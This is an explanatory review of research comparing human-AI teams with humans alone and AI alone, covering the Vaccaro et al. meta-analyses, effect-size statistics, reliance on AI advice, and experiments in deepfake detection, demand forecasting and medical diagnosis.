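# Human-AI teams compared with humans alone and AI alone in deepfake detection, demand forecasting and medical diagnosis

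## What is compared, and how performance is measured

In a human-AI team, a person and an AI system both contribute to one result. For example, a radiologist may read an X-ray with a program's suggested finding on the screen, or a shop planner may correct a computer's sales forecast before ordering stock. People usually form these teams in the hope that two parties with different strengths will make fewer mistakes than one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments conducted since 2020 in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, the teams did better than people working alone but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

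The experiments in the following sections cover three kinds of work. In deepfake detection, a participant watches a video and judges whether it is real or fabricated by software. In demand forecasting, a forecaster estimates how many units customers will buy in a coming period. In medical diagnosis, a doctor reads a case or an image and names the disease, or says whether a particular finding is present. The answers take different forms and are scored in different ways, but in all three kinds of work the experiments compare human-AI teams with humans alone and AI alone.

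### The three-way comparison

A complete experiment yields three scores: H for the person alone, AI for the AI system's unaltered output, and HAI for the team. All three should come from the same cases, or at least from equally hard ones. If the people working alone got blurry X-rays and the team got sharp ones, the gap between their scores would mostly reflect the difference in image quality.

Vaccaro and colleagues define two outcomes from these scores:

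- *Human augmentation*: the team does better than the person alone, HAI > H.
- *Human-AI synergy*: the team does better than both, HAI > max(H, AI).

Synergy implies augmentation, but a team can show augmentation and still perform worse than the AI alone. Some authors call synergy "complementarity". Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, give an equivalent definition based on errors instead of scores, in which the team's loss must be smaller than both the human's and the AI's.

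Many studies don't measure how the AI performs alone. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), some researchers test only whether the team outperforms the person alone. Such a study can demonstrate augmentation, or rule out synergy if the team fails to outperform the person. It can't demonstrate synergy, because that requires the team to outperform the AI alone as well. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore included only experiments that reported scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the team.

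Augmentation, meaning that the team outperforms the person alone, is still a sensible target where law or ethics requires a person to decide, since the AI cannot then be used alone. In other cases, a manager needs to know above all how well the AI performs alone, not just that the team outperforms the person.

### Hotel reviews and bird pictures

*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) illustrates both definitions with one experimental design used on several tasks. The researchers recruited 25 online workers for each arm of each task, and every worker labelled 30 items. In the first arm, workers had no AI. In the second, they saw an AI's answer beside each item. In the third, they also saw a short warning on ten of the items about how poorly the AI did on items of that type.

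The AI was a mock-up whose answers the researchers had fixed. It got 19 of 20 ordinary items right, two of five in one troublesome group, and one of five in another. Its score was therefore 22 out of 30, or 73%, for every participant, although the researchers told participants that it was 90% accurate.

In the hotel task, participants judged whether a review came from a real guest or from someone paid to invent it. People alone scored 55%, barely above chance, while the AI alone scored 73% and the team scored 69%. The team showed augmentation because it scored 14 points higher than people alone, but it did not show synergy because it scored four points lower than the AI. If the AI had not also been tested alone, the result would have looked like a success for teamwork.

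In the bird task, participants picked the species in a photograph from ten options. People alone scored 81%, the AI again scored 73%, and the team scored 90%. The team beat both, which is synergy, but the statistical margin was not wide. The 95% confidence interval for its gain over people alone ran from 0 to 16 points. The team scores in both tasks are for participants who saw the AI's answers with the warnings. Those who saw the answers without the warnings did not significantly outscore people alone on either task.

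A little bookkeeping shows where the gains and losses arise. Start from the AI's score, add the cases where the person corrected a wrong answer, and subtract the cases where the person threw away a right one. The result is the team's score:

HAI = AI + (errors corrected) − (right answers discarded)

The AI alone got 22 answers right in both the bird and hotel tasks. Participants working with it in the bird task averaged about 27, so each corrected at least five of its eight errors on average. Those in the hotel task averaged a little under 21, because each changed about 1.3 more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

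They could have done better. A review is either real or fake, so people warned that the AI is right only 20% of the time should pick the opposite answer. Someone who reversed the AI on both flagged groups and accepted it everywhere else would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that the warnings did not make it clear enough what people should do. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize more broadly that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at telling when it is wrong. Two tasks cannot settle whether this is true, especially since they differ in the number of options as well as in the participants' skill.

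### AI as advisor, and two ways to misuse advice

In both tasks, the AI gave a recommendation and a person made the final decision, an arrangement known as AI as advisor. More than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled had this form. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same studies and found that they typically had a single session with a median of 30 trials, no practice, and no feedback on whether participants' answers were right. Most of what researchers know about advice-taking therefore concerns people who are new to the AI and have had little chance to learn how it behaves.

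In this arrangement, performance depends on whether the person accepts or rejects the AI's advice. *Overreliance* means accepting advice that is wrong. In the bird experiment, for example, one of the troublesome groups was red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers, on which the AI was right once in five pictures. People without AI could tell the two birds apart fairly well, but people who saw the AI's answer with no warning did significantly worse because they accepted it.

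*Underreliance* means rejecting advice that is right. In the hotel-review study, the AI's verdicts were much more accurate than the participants' own, but participants overruled so many correct ones that their final accuracy was lower than the AI's. Underreliance may be more common than overreliance when person and AI disagree. Across ten datasets, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, estimate that people whose first judgment conflicted with the AI's adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Using a model of advice-taking, they attribute these errors largely to people's poor ability to tell good advice from bad.

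Counting how often people agree with the AI does not measure overreliance or underreliance, because someone may agree after being persuaded by the advice or because they had already reached the same answer. To separate the two, an experimenter can ask for an answer, show the advice, then ask again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance by behaviour and found that 20 used this kind of step-by-step procedure. They also point out that people can score well by accepting everything an accurate system tells them, without judging whether it is right. In the hotel task, a participant who accepted every verdict would have shown no underreliance and the maximum possible overreliance, yet scored 73%, which is higher than the team's score.

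### Hedges' g

Pooling experiments requires a common scale, since one may report percentage points and another minutes or units of stock. The usual choice in this literature is Hedges' g, named after the statistician Larry Hedges. It is the difference between two average scores divided by their spread, with a correction for small samples:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / SD

M₁ is the team's average and M₂ the average of the baseline. For augmentation the baseline is the person alone; for synergy it is whichever of the person and the AI has the better average. SD is the pooled standard deviation, a weighted combination of the spread in the two groups:

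SD = √[ ((n₁ − 1)·SD₁² + (n₂ − 1)·SD₂²) / (n₁ + n₂ − 2) ]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of participants. J is the correction. Small samples tend to exaggerate a standardised difference, as *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* explains, and J shrinks it slightly:

J = 1 − 3 / (4·df − 1), with df = n₁ + n₂ − 2

In an invented experiment, each arm has 20 participants and a standard deviation of 10 points. The team averages 70%, the AI alone 75% and people alone 62%. For synergy, the baseline is the AI, so the raw difference is (70 − 75)/10 = −0.50. With df = 38, J is 1 − 3/151, or 0.98, and g is −0.49. For augmentation, the baseline is the person, and g is 0.98 × (70 − 62)/10 = 0.78. By convention, a g of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so this team shows a nearly large augmentation and a medium loss against the AI. When lower numbers are better,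 as with forecast error or time taken, Vaccaro and colleagues multiply the scores by −1 so that a positive g always means the team did better.

The formula also needs a standard deviation for the AI. A fixed algorithm always gives the same answer to the same case, so its scores vary only because participants see different cases. Vaccaro and colleagues use the individual participant as their unit, and score both the person and the AI on that person's set of cases. Suppose Ann and Ben each see 30 videos drawn at random from a large collection. If the algorithm is right on 24 of Ann's videos and 21 of Ben's, it scores 80% on her set and 70% on his. The AI's average and standard deviation are calculated from its scores on all the participants' sets.

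An experiment's design can change g even when the team's performance stays the same. Cabrera and colleagues gave every participant exactly eight AI errors, so the AI's accuracy did not vary between participants. If the AI's accuracy also did not vary in the invented experiment, the pooled standard deviation would fall from 10 to about 7, and the same five-point loss would give a g of about −0.7. The value of g is a good guide to the direction of an effect but a rough one to its size, and it cannot be converted into percentage points without the pooled standard deviation.

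### Why the choice of score matters

The definitions so far leave "better" undefined, and the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of humans alone, AI alone and human-AI teams. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Forecast error is the average distance between the forecast and what happened, so large misses count for more than small ones. Profit also depends on whether the forecast was too high or too low, because running out of stock and having too much of it rarely cost the same.

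A hypothetical example shows how far the three can diverge. A shop buys pastries for $2 each, sells them for $10 each and throws away any left over. Customers want 100 pastries on each of four days, and the shop orders exactly the number forecast.

| Arrangement | Forecasts over four days | Exactly right | Average error | Profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 100, 100, 100, 60 | 75% | 10 units | $720 |
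| AI alone | 95, 95, 95, 95 | 0% | 5 units | $760 |
| Human-AI team | 112, 112, 112, 112 | 0% | 12 units | $776 |

The person wins on accuracy, the AI on forecast error and the team on profit. Judged by profit, this team achieves synergy; judged by forecast error, it is worse than either party alone. The reason is that a missing pastry loses $8 of profit and a surplus one loses $2, so ordering too many is the cheaper mistake. A study of forecast error would count the team's upward change as a failure, and a study of the till would count it as good judgment. (A shop could also keep the AI's forecast and add a safety margin when ordering, which separates the prediction from the decision.)

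Accuracy can mislead in diagnosis because it counts a missed tumour and a false alarm as equal errors. Suppose ten of 1,000 scans show a tumour. An AI that calls every scan healthy is 99% accurate but misses every patient who needs treatment. A team that finds all ten tumours and raises 30 false alarms is 97% accurate, though few patients would prefer the AI. A referee for the meta-analysis raised this objection in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, arguing that hospitals and courts keep people involved because they fear rare, serious errors, which average performance does not capture. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and proposed scores that weight each kind of error by its expected harm. The objection limits what a negative average can prove, but whether people catch the rare errors has to be measured separately.

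Ferrario and colleagues observe that synergy is purely relative, so a team that is right 40% of the time achieves it if the person alone is right 30% of the time and the AI alone 35%. The measure also doesn't account for the extra time, training and attention the gain required. A hospital could double its reading time for one extra point of accuracy and still achieve synergy, even if patients waited longer as a result. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that researchers defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured short-term performance on the task rather than effects on patients or the health system.

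## Two meta-analyses of human-AI teams

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. Vaccaro and colleagues have produced two on human-AI teams. The first, from 2024, covers mostly older AI systems that classify or predict. The second, from October 2026, covers generative AI, which produces text, images or code. In both, teams on average did better than humans alone (augmentation) but did not beat the better of the human or the AI working alone (synergy). Results varied widely between tasks. In the 2024 data, the average team did not do worse than the AI alone.

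### Finding and pooling 106 experiments

For the 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues searched three research databases for papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 whose abstracts mentioned people, AI, some form of collaboration and an experiment. They also followed citations to and from every paper that qualified. To qualify, a paper had to be in English and peer-reviewed, report all three scores from an original experiment, and give enough detail to calculate Hedges' g. The search found 5,126 papers, and 74 qualified. When a paper showed its results only in a chart, the researchers asked its authors for the numbers and, if they got no reply, measured the values on the chart.

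The 74 papers contained 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes. Each effect size is a value of g that compares one version of the team with the baseline on one measure of performance, so an experiment that tested three forms of AI advice on two measures could contribute six. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, count 48 effect sizes from a single paper on classifying images.

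Effect sizes from the same experiment are not independent. Suppose three groups get different kinds of AI advice, and the researchers compare all three with the same group of people working alone. If that group happens to do badly, all three teams look good. Counting them as three separate pieces of evidence would make the result look more certain than it is. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore used a three-level model:

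g_ij = μ + u_j + v_ij + e_ij

Here g_ij is the i-th effect size in experiment j, and μ is the average effect across all experiments. The term u_j is how far experiment j's average effect departs from μ, for example because of its task or participants. The term v_ij is how far the effect for one condition or measure departs from its experiment's average, and e_ij is chance error from testing a limited number of people. The model estimates the size of each kind of variation and weights the effect sizes accordingly. The researchers also adjusted the confidence intervals to account for several teams sharing a comparison group.

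### What the average team gained and lost

The average team beat people alone by g = 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), a medium to large gain. It lost to the better of the two parties by 0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07 for the team's difference), a small loss. The results depended heavily on which party was better alone:

| Team compared with | All 370 effects | AI better alone (249) | Person better alone (121) |
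|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | +0.64 | +0.74 | +0.40 |
| AI alone | +0.30 | −0.53 | +2.20 |
| Better of the two | −0.23 | −0.54 | +0.46 |

Where the AI was stronger, its advice helped people a lot, but the team still fell about half a standard deviation short of the AI's own score. Where the person was stronger, the team beat both. (In the last column, the first and third rows make the same comparison, since the person is the better party. They differ slightly because each row comes from a separate model. When the researchers analysed those 121 effects by themselves, both figures came to 0.39.)

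The authors originally used the term "weak synergy" for cases where a strong AI helps a weaker person do better than they would alone. A referee for Nature Human Behaviour questioned the term because Google and Photoshop also do this, and the authors changed it to "augmentation".

Across all studies, teams averaged 0.30 higher than AI alone, although the interval (−0.03 to 0.62) just includes zero. That average combines a loss of 0.53 where the AI was better than the person with a gain of 2.20 where the person was better. Weighting the two by their numbers of effects gives 0.36, close to the overall estimate of 0.30. The 2024 data therefore support the claim that teams do worse than AI alone on tasks where the AI is better than the person, but not the claim that they do worse in general.

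Teams scored below the stronger party only when that party was the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that this rules out simple averaging of the person's and the AI's scores, which would put the team below the stronger party whichever it was. The difference may arise because the person usually had the last word. Someone more accurate than the AI can safely ignore its poor advice, but overruling good advice makes a less accurate person's decisions worse.

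### Type of task, year of publication and explanations

The researchers also tested whether features of the experiments, called moderators, were associated with larger or smaller effects. One moderator was the type of task. In decision tasks, participants chose from a set of options or gave a number. In creation tasks, they produced something open-ended, such as a text. Compared with the better of the human alone and the AI alone, teams did worse on decision tasks (effect size −0.27, from 336 effects) and better on creation tasks (0.19, from 34 effects). The gain on creation tasks was not statistically significant (interval −0.09 to 0.48), but the difference between the two types of task was.

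Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation work suits teams because it mixes parts that need insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. But the advantage of creation tasks may partly reflect how weak the AI systems of 2020 to 2023 were at producing content. On these tasks, teams beat AI alone by 1.07 but people alone by only 0.52, which suggests that the people were usually stronger than the AI, and teams generally did well when the person was stronger. The researchers tested each moderator in a separate model, so the analysis cannot show which explanation is right.

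Results also improved over time. The average difference between the team and the better party was −0.56 for papers from 2020, −0.47 for 2021, +0.01 for 2022 and +0.11 for 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues call this a potential sign of progress, though slow compared with the progress of AI itself. The trend may reflect a larger share of tasks on which the AI was the weaker party, rather than better teamwork. That would fit the separate comparisons with each party. Teams' results against AI alone rose from −0.21 in 2020 to +0.82 in 2022 and were +0.67 in 2023, while their gains over people alone stayed at about 0.6 from 2020 to 2022 and reached 0.81 in 2023. Results also differed by type of AI. Teams using simpler statistical models scored 0.59 below the better party, while teams using deep learning, the technology behind modern image recognition and chatbots, roughly matched it (−0.02).

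Many designers of AI tools add explanations to help people judge the advice better. In the pooled data, explanations made almost no difference. The average was −0.25 with an explanation and −0.21 without. Showing how confident the AI was made no significant difference either, and experts and non-experts had the same average, −0.23. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers should pay less attention to explanations and confidence displays and more to the type of task, the relative strength of the human and the AI, and how they divide the work.

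Berger and colleagues think this dismisses explanations too early. In their re-analysis, they separated the experiments that told participants the right answer after their attempts from those that didn't. Without such feedback, explanations were associated with a clear loss compared with the human or AI alone, whichever did better (−0.31, with a 95% credible interval of −0.48 to −0.11). With feedback, they were associated with a gain (+0.30), although this estimate rests on 24 effects and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. They reason that an explanation helps people recognise bad advice only if they can find out which advice was bad. The direction of the effect stayed the same when they controlled for each of the original moderators in turn. But only ten of the 74 papers gave any feedback, and none compared participants who got it with otherwise similar participants who didn't, so the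 difference could come from something else those ten papers had in common.

### Three experiments that divided the work

In most of the decision tasks, the AI advised the human. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned the human and the AI different parts of the work in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues describe all three experiments, which divided the work in quite different ways.

Lee and colleagues (2021) studied physical therapists assessing patients in rehabilitation. The therapists looked at an analysis of each patient and told the AI which features of the patient's movements to consider. The AI then produced the assessment, a reversal of the usual arrangement. The team was right 93% of the time, compared with 87% for the AI alone and 75% for the therapists alone.

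Hemmer and colleagues (2023) divided the cases between people and a model instead. They trained the model to classify images and to predict how well a person would classify each one. The model classified an image itself when its predicted chance of being right was higher than the person's, and otherwise passed the image to the person. People alone scored 67%, the model alone 75% and the team 84%. Assigning images at random would have scored between 67% and 75%, so the extra nine points or more came from sending images to whichever was more likely to classify them correctly.

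Lai and colleagues (2022) had an AI summarise posts and people edit the summaries. On a seven-point quality scale, people writing alone scored 5.8, the AI alone 4.7 and the team 5.5. The team did worse than people alone even though people outperformed the AI and the task involved creating content, two conditions that favoured teams elsewhere in the data. Starting from a mediocre draft seems to have held the editors back.

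The three experiments produced four effect sizes. On average, the teams outperformed the better of the human or AI alone by 0.22, but the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true average could range from a near-medium loss to a large gain. The two successes show that a team can beat an AI that is stronger than the person, as long as the person contributes where it helps.

### Deepfakes, demand forecasts and diagnoses

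*Humans and AI* (2024), MIT Sloan's press release for the first meta-analysis, states that on decision tasks such as classifying deepfakes, forecasting demand and diagnosing medical cases, "human-AI teams often underperformed against AI alone". It gives no figures for these examples and names no studies.

The meta-analysis has no separate estimate for any of the three, because the researchers recorded the type of data in each experiment but not the field of work. The nearest groups are numeric data for demand forecasts, video for deepfakes and images for many medical diagnoses:

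| Type of data | Effects | Team against better party | Team against AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 24 | −1.08 (−1.28 to −0.89) | −1.05 (−1.26 to −0.85) |
| Video | 8 | −0.03 (−0.39 to 0.32) | +0.46 (−0.10 to 1.02) |
| Image | 164 | +0.07 (−0.22 to 0.36) | +0.69 (0.23 to 1.16) |

The figures for numeric data fit the claim about demand forecasting well. Human-AI teams did worse than the AI alone by more than one standard deviation, which is a large loss, and the interval is narrow. But the group is not limited to sales forecasts, since numeric data can also describe houses or loan applicants. Only studies of demand forecasting can show whether planners lose as much.

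The pooled data on deepfakes give the claim little support. Teams working with video did about as well as the better of the human or the AI alone, and did better on average than the AI alone. With only eight effects, a moderate loss against the better of the two is still possible. Another article, MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, repeats the examples of demand forecasting and medical diagnosis but does not mention deepfakes.

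Diagnosis is harder to check because the image group mixes medical scans with photographs of birds and other subjects, and because doctors often work from text or test results instead. The pooled experiments with doctors include one on recognising skin cancer and another on choosing antidepressants. Vaccaro and colleagues cite a 2022 study of medical decision-making by Reverberi and colleagues as an example of a team outperforming both the humans and the AI. Newer evidence is also mixed. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) compares teams with doctors alone and AI alone on seven medical datasets. Teams outperformed both on three of them, one of X-rays and two of endoscopy images. On the other four, which included MRI scans and heart recordings, the AI was better than unaided doctors, and the doctors did not correct enough of its errors for the team to outperform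 it.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) have made their results public in *Human-AI Synergy Dataset*, and regrouping them by field could give a firmer answer. The press release's claim is modest because it is qualified by "often". It is well supported for forecasting, plausible for diagnosis and doubtful for deepfakes.

### The 2026 update on generative AI

The experiments in the first meta-analysis came out before July 2023, so few of them used chatbots or other generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covered only generative AI, excluding simple predictive models and mock-ups. Unlike the first meta-analysis, it used AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, to find, screen and read papers and extract the numbers. The agents repeat the search on a schedule, so the results change as new papers appear.

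The search began in June 2026 with 1,759 papers from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. The agents then followed citations and had 15,495 papers by late October. They kept 2,403 after reading the titles and abstracts, and 420 after looking for the full text. These supplied 1,955 effect sizes. The total is large partly because the entry rule was looser than in 2024. A paper had to report scores for people alone and for the team, but it did not have to report them for the AI alone.

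Teams using generative AI beat people alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), close to the 0.64 in the 2024 meta-analysis. They lost to whichever of the person or the AI did better alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The second result uses only 171 effects from 54 experiments, because the other experiments did not test the AI alone. Fewer than one in ten of the effects therefore help show whether using a team was better than leaving the job to the AI. The experiments that did test the AI alone may also be unusual. Researchers might be more inclined to run that test when they already suspect that the AI is better than people, and teams tend to lose in those cases.

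The loss of 0.35 also depends heavily on a few experiments. A standard check identified eight of the 54 as outliers, with results far from those expected based on the other experiments. Without them the loss shrinks to 0.20, though it remains statistically significant. Removing outliers from the 2024 data changed the loss only from 0.23 to 0.25. With outliers removed, the two analyses nearly agree, so there is no good reason to think that generative AI has made teams worse. There is also no sign that the improvement from 2020 to 2023 continued. The gain over people alone was steadier, falling from 0.53 to 0.45 without 49 outliers among 451 experiments.

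Some of the 2024 patterns reappeared. Teams beat people alone by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where the person was stronger. In the latter case, the comparison with people alone is also a comparison with the better party, so the 2024 finding that teams do best when the person is stronger does not seem to carry over to generative AI. The types of task may explain the difference. People and generative AI performed about equally well on creation tasks, while the AI was clearly ahead on decision tasks.

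Dividing the work between people and AI was associated with larger gains over people alone (p = 0.005) and with better results relative to whichever did better alone (p = 0.031). This agrees with the few earlier experiments and rests on more evidence. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002), although they had made no difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. Online crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants.

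The researchers checked the agents' work on the automated analysis in two ways. They reviewed 30 papers themselves at each of three stages (screening, full-text review and extraction), but describe this as a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability. They then had an agent built on another company's model repeat the exercise with its own samples of 30. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions. The researchers attribute the full-text disagreements to cases where the auditing agent could not get the text. In the extracted results, the auditing agent found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or numbers of participants.

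These are good results from small samples. Even if 30 papers contain no errors, up to about 10% of all the papers could still contain one. Two AI models may also misread the same awkward table in the same way. A few wrong numbers would hardly matter among 1,955 effects, but could matter among 171, where eight experiments account for much of the average loss.

### Limits of the averages

Both averages are poor guides to how any particular team will perform. In the 2024 data, chance error accounts for only about 2% of the variation in how teams compared with the better party. Differences between experiments account for 74%, and differences between conditions within the same experiment account for 24%. The true effects have a standard deviation of about 1.1, almost five times the average loss of 0.23. If they are normally distributed, roughly 42% are above zero, meaning the team outperformed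 the better party. The share is similar in the raw results, where 140 of the 315 effects from decision tasks scored on accuracy were positive. Even where the AI was the stronger party, about three in ten true effects are above zero by the same calculation. Results varied almost as much in the 2026 experiments.

Whether the average loss differs from zero depends partly on the statistical method. Berger and colleagues fitted several Bayesian models, some of which allow for unpublished results. Their overall average was close to zero, and the evidence for zero over some other value was about 3.5 to 1. But that average gives the few experiments with feedback as much weight as all the others combined, so it does not directly contradict the figure of −0.23. For experiments without feedback, they estimated a loss of 0.17, with an interval that just reaches zero.

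Missing studies could also distort the averages. If researchers publish small experiments mainly when the results are impressive, those experiments will show larger effects than big ones. Egger's test, which checks for that pattern, found it in both meta-analyses for the comparison with people alone, so teams' true gains over people may be smaller than 0.64 and 0.53. A second method used in 2026 estimated that no results were missing. For the comparison with the better party, Egger's test found no significant pattern in either year. Vaccaro and colleagues add that journals are more likely to favour successful teams than failed ones, which would hide losses.

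The moderators are only possible causes, because experiments that divide the work may also have better AI, more skilled participants or more suitable tasks. The researchers also did not correct the 2026 results for the number of factors they tested. With about a dozen comparisons, a p-value of 0.031 for division of labour is modest evidence.

The experiments also differ from ordinary work with current AI. Berger and colleagues classified all 370 effects in the first meta-analysis as coming from laboratory or online settings rather than routine practice. The second meta-analysis is more recent, but it accepts only peer-reviewed papers, which usually appear well after the experiment, so many of the AI systems in it will be weaker than those available in late 2026. Better AI should raise the team's score, but it also raises the score of the AI alone. One of the journal's referees predicted in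 2023 that, as the technology improved, teams would rarely beat the better of the human or AI alone on average performance. The results for generative AI are consistent with that so far.

The baseline in both analyses is also too high on average, which makes teams look worse by comparison. The researchers compared the team with whichever of the human or the AI had the higher observed average, and observed averages are partly luck. Suppose a person, an AI and a team would all score exactly 70% in the long run. If the person happens to score 72% in one experiment and the AI 69%, the baseline becomes 72%, and a team that scores its usual 70% appears to have lost. In the next experiment the AI may be the lucky one, and the team appears to lose again.

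This bias is larger when the two parties perform about equally well. If they are equally good and each score is the mean of 25 participants, each mean has a standard error of 0.2 standard deviations, and the higher one exceeds the true value by an average of 0.2/√π, or about 0.11 standard deviations. With 100 participants, the excess falls to about 0.06. If one party is better by half a standard deviation, chance seldom changes which one scores higher, and the bias with 25 participants is less than 0.01.

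The bias could therefore account for part of the overall loss of 0.23, and it matters most for creation tasks, where people and generative AI perform about equally well. The loss of 0.54 where the AI was stronger is nearly five times the bias in the 25-participant case, so the bias cannot explain it. Comparisons with people alone or with AI alone avoid the bias because the baseline is fixed in advance. Experimenters could also avoid it by using one set of cases to find out whether people or the AI perform better, and a second set to compare the better performer with the team.

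## Detecting deepfake videos

MIT Sloan's press release lists deepfakes among the tasks on which human-AI teams often do worse than AI alone, although teams in the pooled video experiments roughly matched humans alone or AI alone, whichever was better. In a large experiment that better supports the claim, people became more accurate after seeing the verdict of a deepfake detector, a program that estimates how likely a video is to be fake, but they remained less accurate than the detector. The combination outperformed both people alone and the detector alone only when the researchers averaged the answers of many people who had seen the detector's verdicts.

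### Two online experiments with 15,016 people

Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021) ran both experiments in *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* on a public website. Most of their videos came from the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a 2019–2020 competition with $1 million in prizes. Each clip lasts ten seconds and shows an unknown actor saying something uncontroversial in a nondescript place. The fakes alter only the picture, so viewers had to judge by sight. The winning model, out of 2,116 entries, finds the faces in a sample of still frames and estimates the probability that the video is fake. It correctly classified 65% of the 4,000 clips the organisers held back for the final test.

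In the first experiment, 5,524 visitors saw a fake next to the original and chose the one they thought was fake. Of the 882 who judged at least ten pairs, 82% scored above the model's 65%. This is only a rough comparison, because the visitors knew that exactly one video in each pair was fake, whereas the model judged single videos, and different ones. The website also revealed the right answer after every pair, but the researchers found no evidence that people improved over their first ten pairs.

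The second experiment allows a direct comparison. The researchers recruited 304 of its 9,492 participants to resemble the US population, and the rest found the website themselves. Participants watched one video at a time from a set of 54. Fifty were random clips from the held-back collection, half of them fake. The other four were a real and a fake video each of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin.

After each video, the participant set a slider that ran from complete confidence that it was real to complete confidence that it was fake. The website then showed the model's probability, and the participant could move the slider again. An answer counted as right if the slider was on the correct side of the midpoint. The first position gives a score for the person alone, and the final position gives a score for the team. The researchers ran the model on the same videos to get the score for AI alone.

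### Why the model scored 65%, 78% and 80%

*Diverse Misinformation* (Lovato, St-Onge and colleagues, 2022) lists these results as 66% for people alone, 65% for the model alone and 73% for people who saw the model's prediction. By those figures, the team did better than either people or the model alone, which would be synergy. But the 65% is the model's score on all 4,000 held-out clips, most of which the participants never saw. On the 50 clips they did judge, the model scored 80%, higher than the team's 73%.

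| Videos | Model's right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All held-back clips | about 2,600 of 4,000 | 65% |
| The 50 clips in the experiment | 40 of 50 | 80% |
| The 50 clips and the four political videos | 42 of 54 | 78% |

The 78% comes from a reanalysis by Berger and colleagues, who included the political videos when they used the data to test a tie-breaking scheme. The model classified both real political videos correctly and both fakes incorrectly, which changes its score from 40 out of 50 to 42 out of 54. The gap between 65% and 80% is harder to explain. A model with 65% accuracy would classify at least 40 of 50 random clips correctly in only about one sample in fifty, so these clips may have been unusually easy for it.

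On the same 50 clips, the recruited participants scored 66% before seeing the model's probability and 73% afterwards. The team did seven points better than people alone but seven points worse than the model, which is augmentation without synergy. Groh and colleagues write in their abstract that participants with access to the model's prediction "are more accurate than either alone". On these clips, that is true of the participants' averaged answers but not of the typical individual.

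Even the 80% score understates how well the model could detect deepfakes. According to the scores for each video, it gave the wrong verdict on only three of the 50 clips. On seven others it gave a probability of exactly 50%, which the researchers counted as a failure. Deciding those seven by coin toss would raise its expected score to 43.5 out of 50, or 87%. People chose 50% less often, in 5% of their answers, so the same scoring change would help them less.

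### How people used the model's predictions

Participants changed their answer in 24% of trials and crossed the midpoint in 12%. On average, they became 10.4% more accurate on the 40 clips that the model got right and 2.7% less accurate on the other ten. The model's output made them less accurate on eight of those ten. The average drop was small partly because seven of these outputs were noncommittal.

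Participants' accuracy fell further when the model was confidently wrong. The model gave the fake Kim video a 2% probability of being fake, and the share of participants who identified it correctly fell from 56% to 34%. It gave the fake Putin video 8%, and the share fell from 70% to 55%. In both cases, participants had been doing better than the model but then overrelied on it. Groh and colleagues suggest that the model failed because it was trained on face swaps, while the political fakes altered lip movements. Viewers could also consider evidence that the model did not use, such as whether Kim was likely to give a speech in English.

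On the ordinary clips, underreliance on the model was the larger problem. Participants scored 73%. If they had adopted the model's verdict whenever it gave one and judged the seven undecided clips themselves with 66% accuracy, they would have scored (40 + 7 × 0.66)/50, or about 89%. Nearly all of that gain would have come from following the model, since guessing at random on those seven would still have given 87%.

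Averaging many people's answers worked better than relying on one person. The recruited participants' average first answer was on the correct side of the midpoint for 76% of clips. The figure was 80% for visitors who found the website themselves, and 86% for those visitors who judged at least ten videos. Averaging partly cancels out individual mistakes, as long as most people are not making the same one.

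The researchers also compared the averaged answers with the model using AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real video. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The model scored 95.7% and the recruited crowd 93.6%. The average of the answers people gave after seeing the model's probabilities beat both at every false-alarm rate. This is synergy, but it took a model and roughly 85 people for every clip. An office with one reviewer per video would probably get something closer to the individual result.

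### Disrupting face perception

People normally perceive a face as a whole, and they recognise faces less well when the picture is upside down or its parts are out of line. To find out whether this ability helps people spot deepfakes, Groh and colleagues altered half of the videos that participants saw. They turned some upside down, shifted the top half of the face sideways in others, and put a black strip over the eyes in the rest. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, on a scale that also rewards confidence in right answers:

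| Alteration | Recruited participants | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Upside down | −4.3 | −12.1 |
| Halves of the face misaligned | −6.1 | +1.1 |
| Eyes covered | −4.4 | −0.3 |

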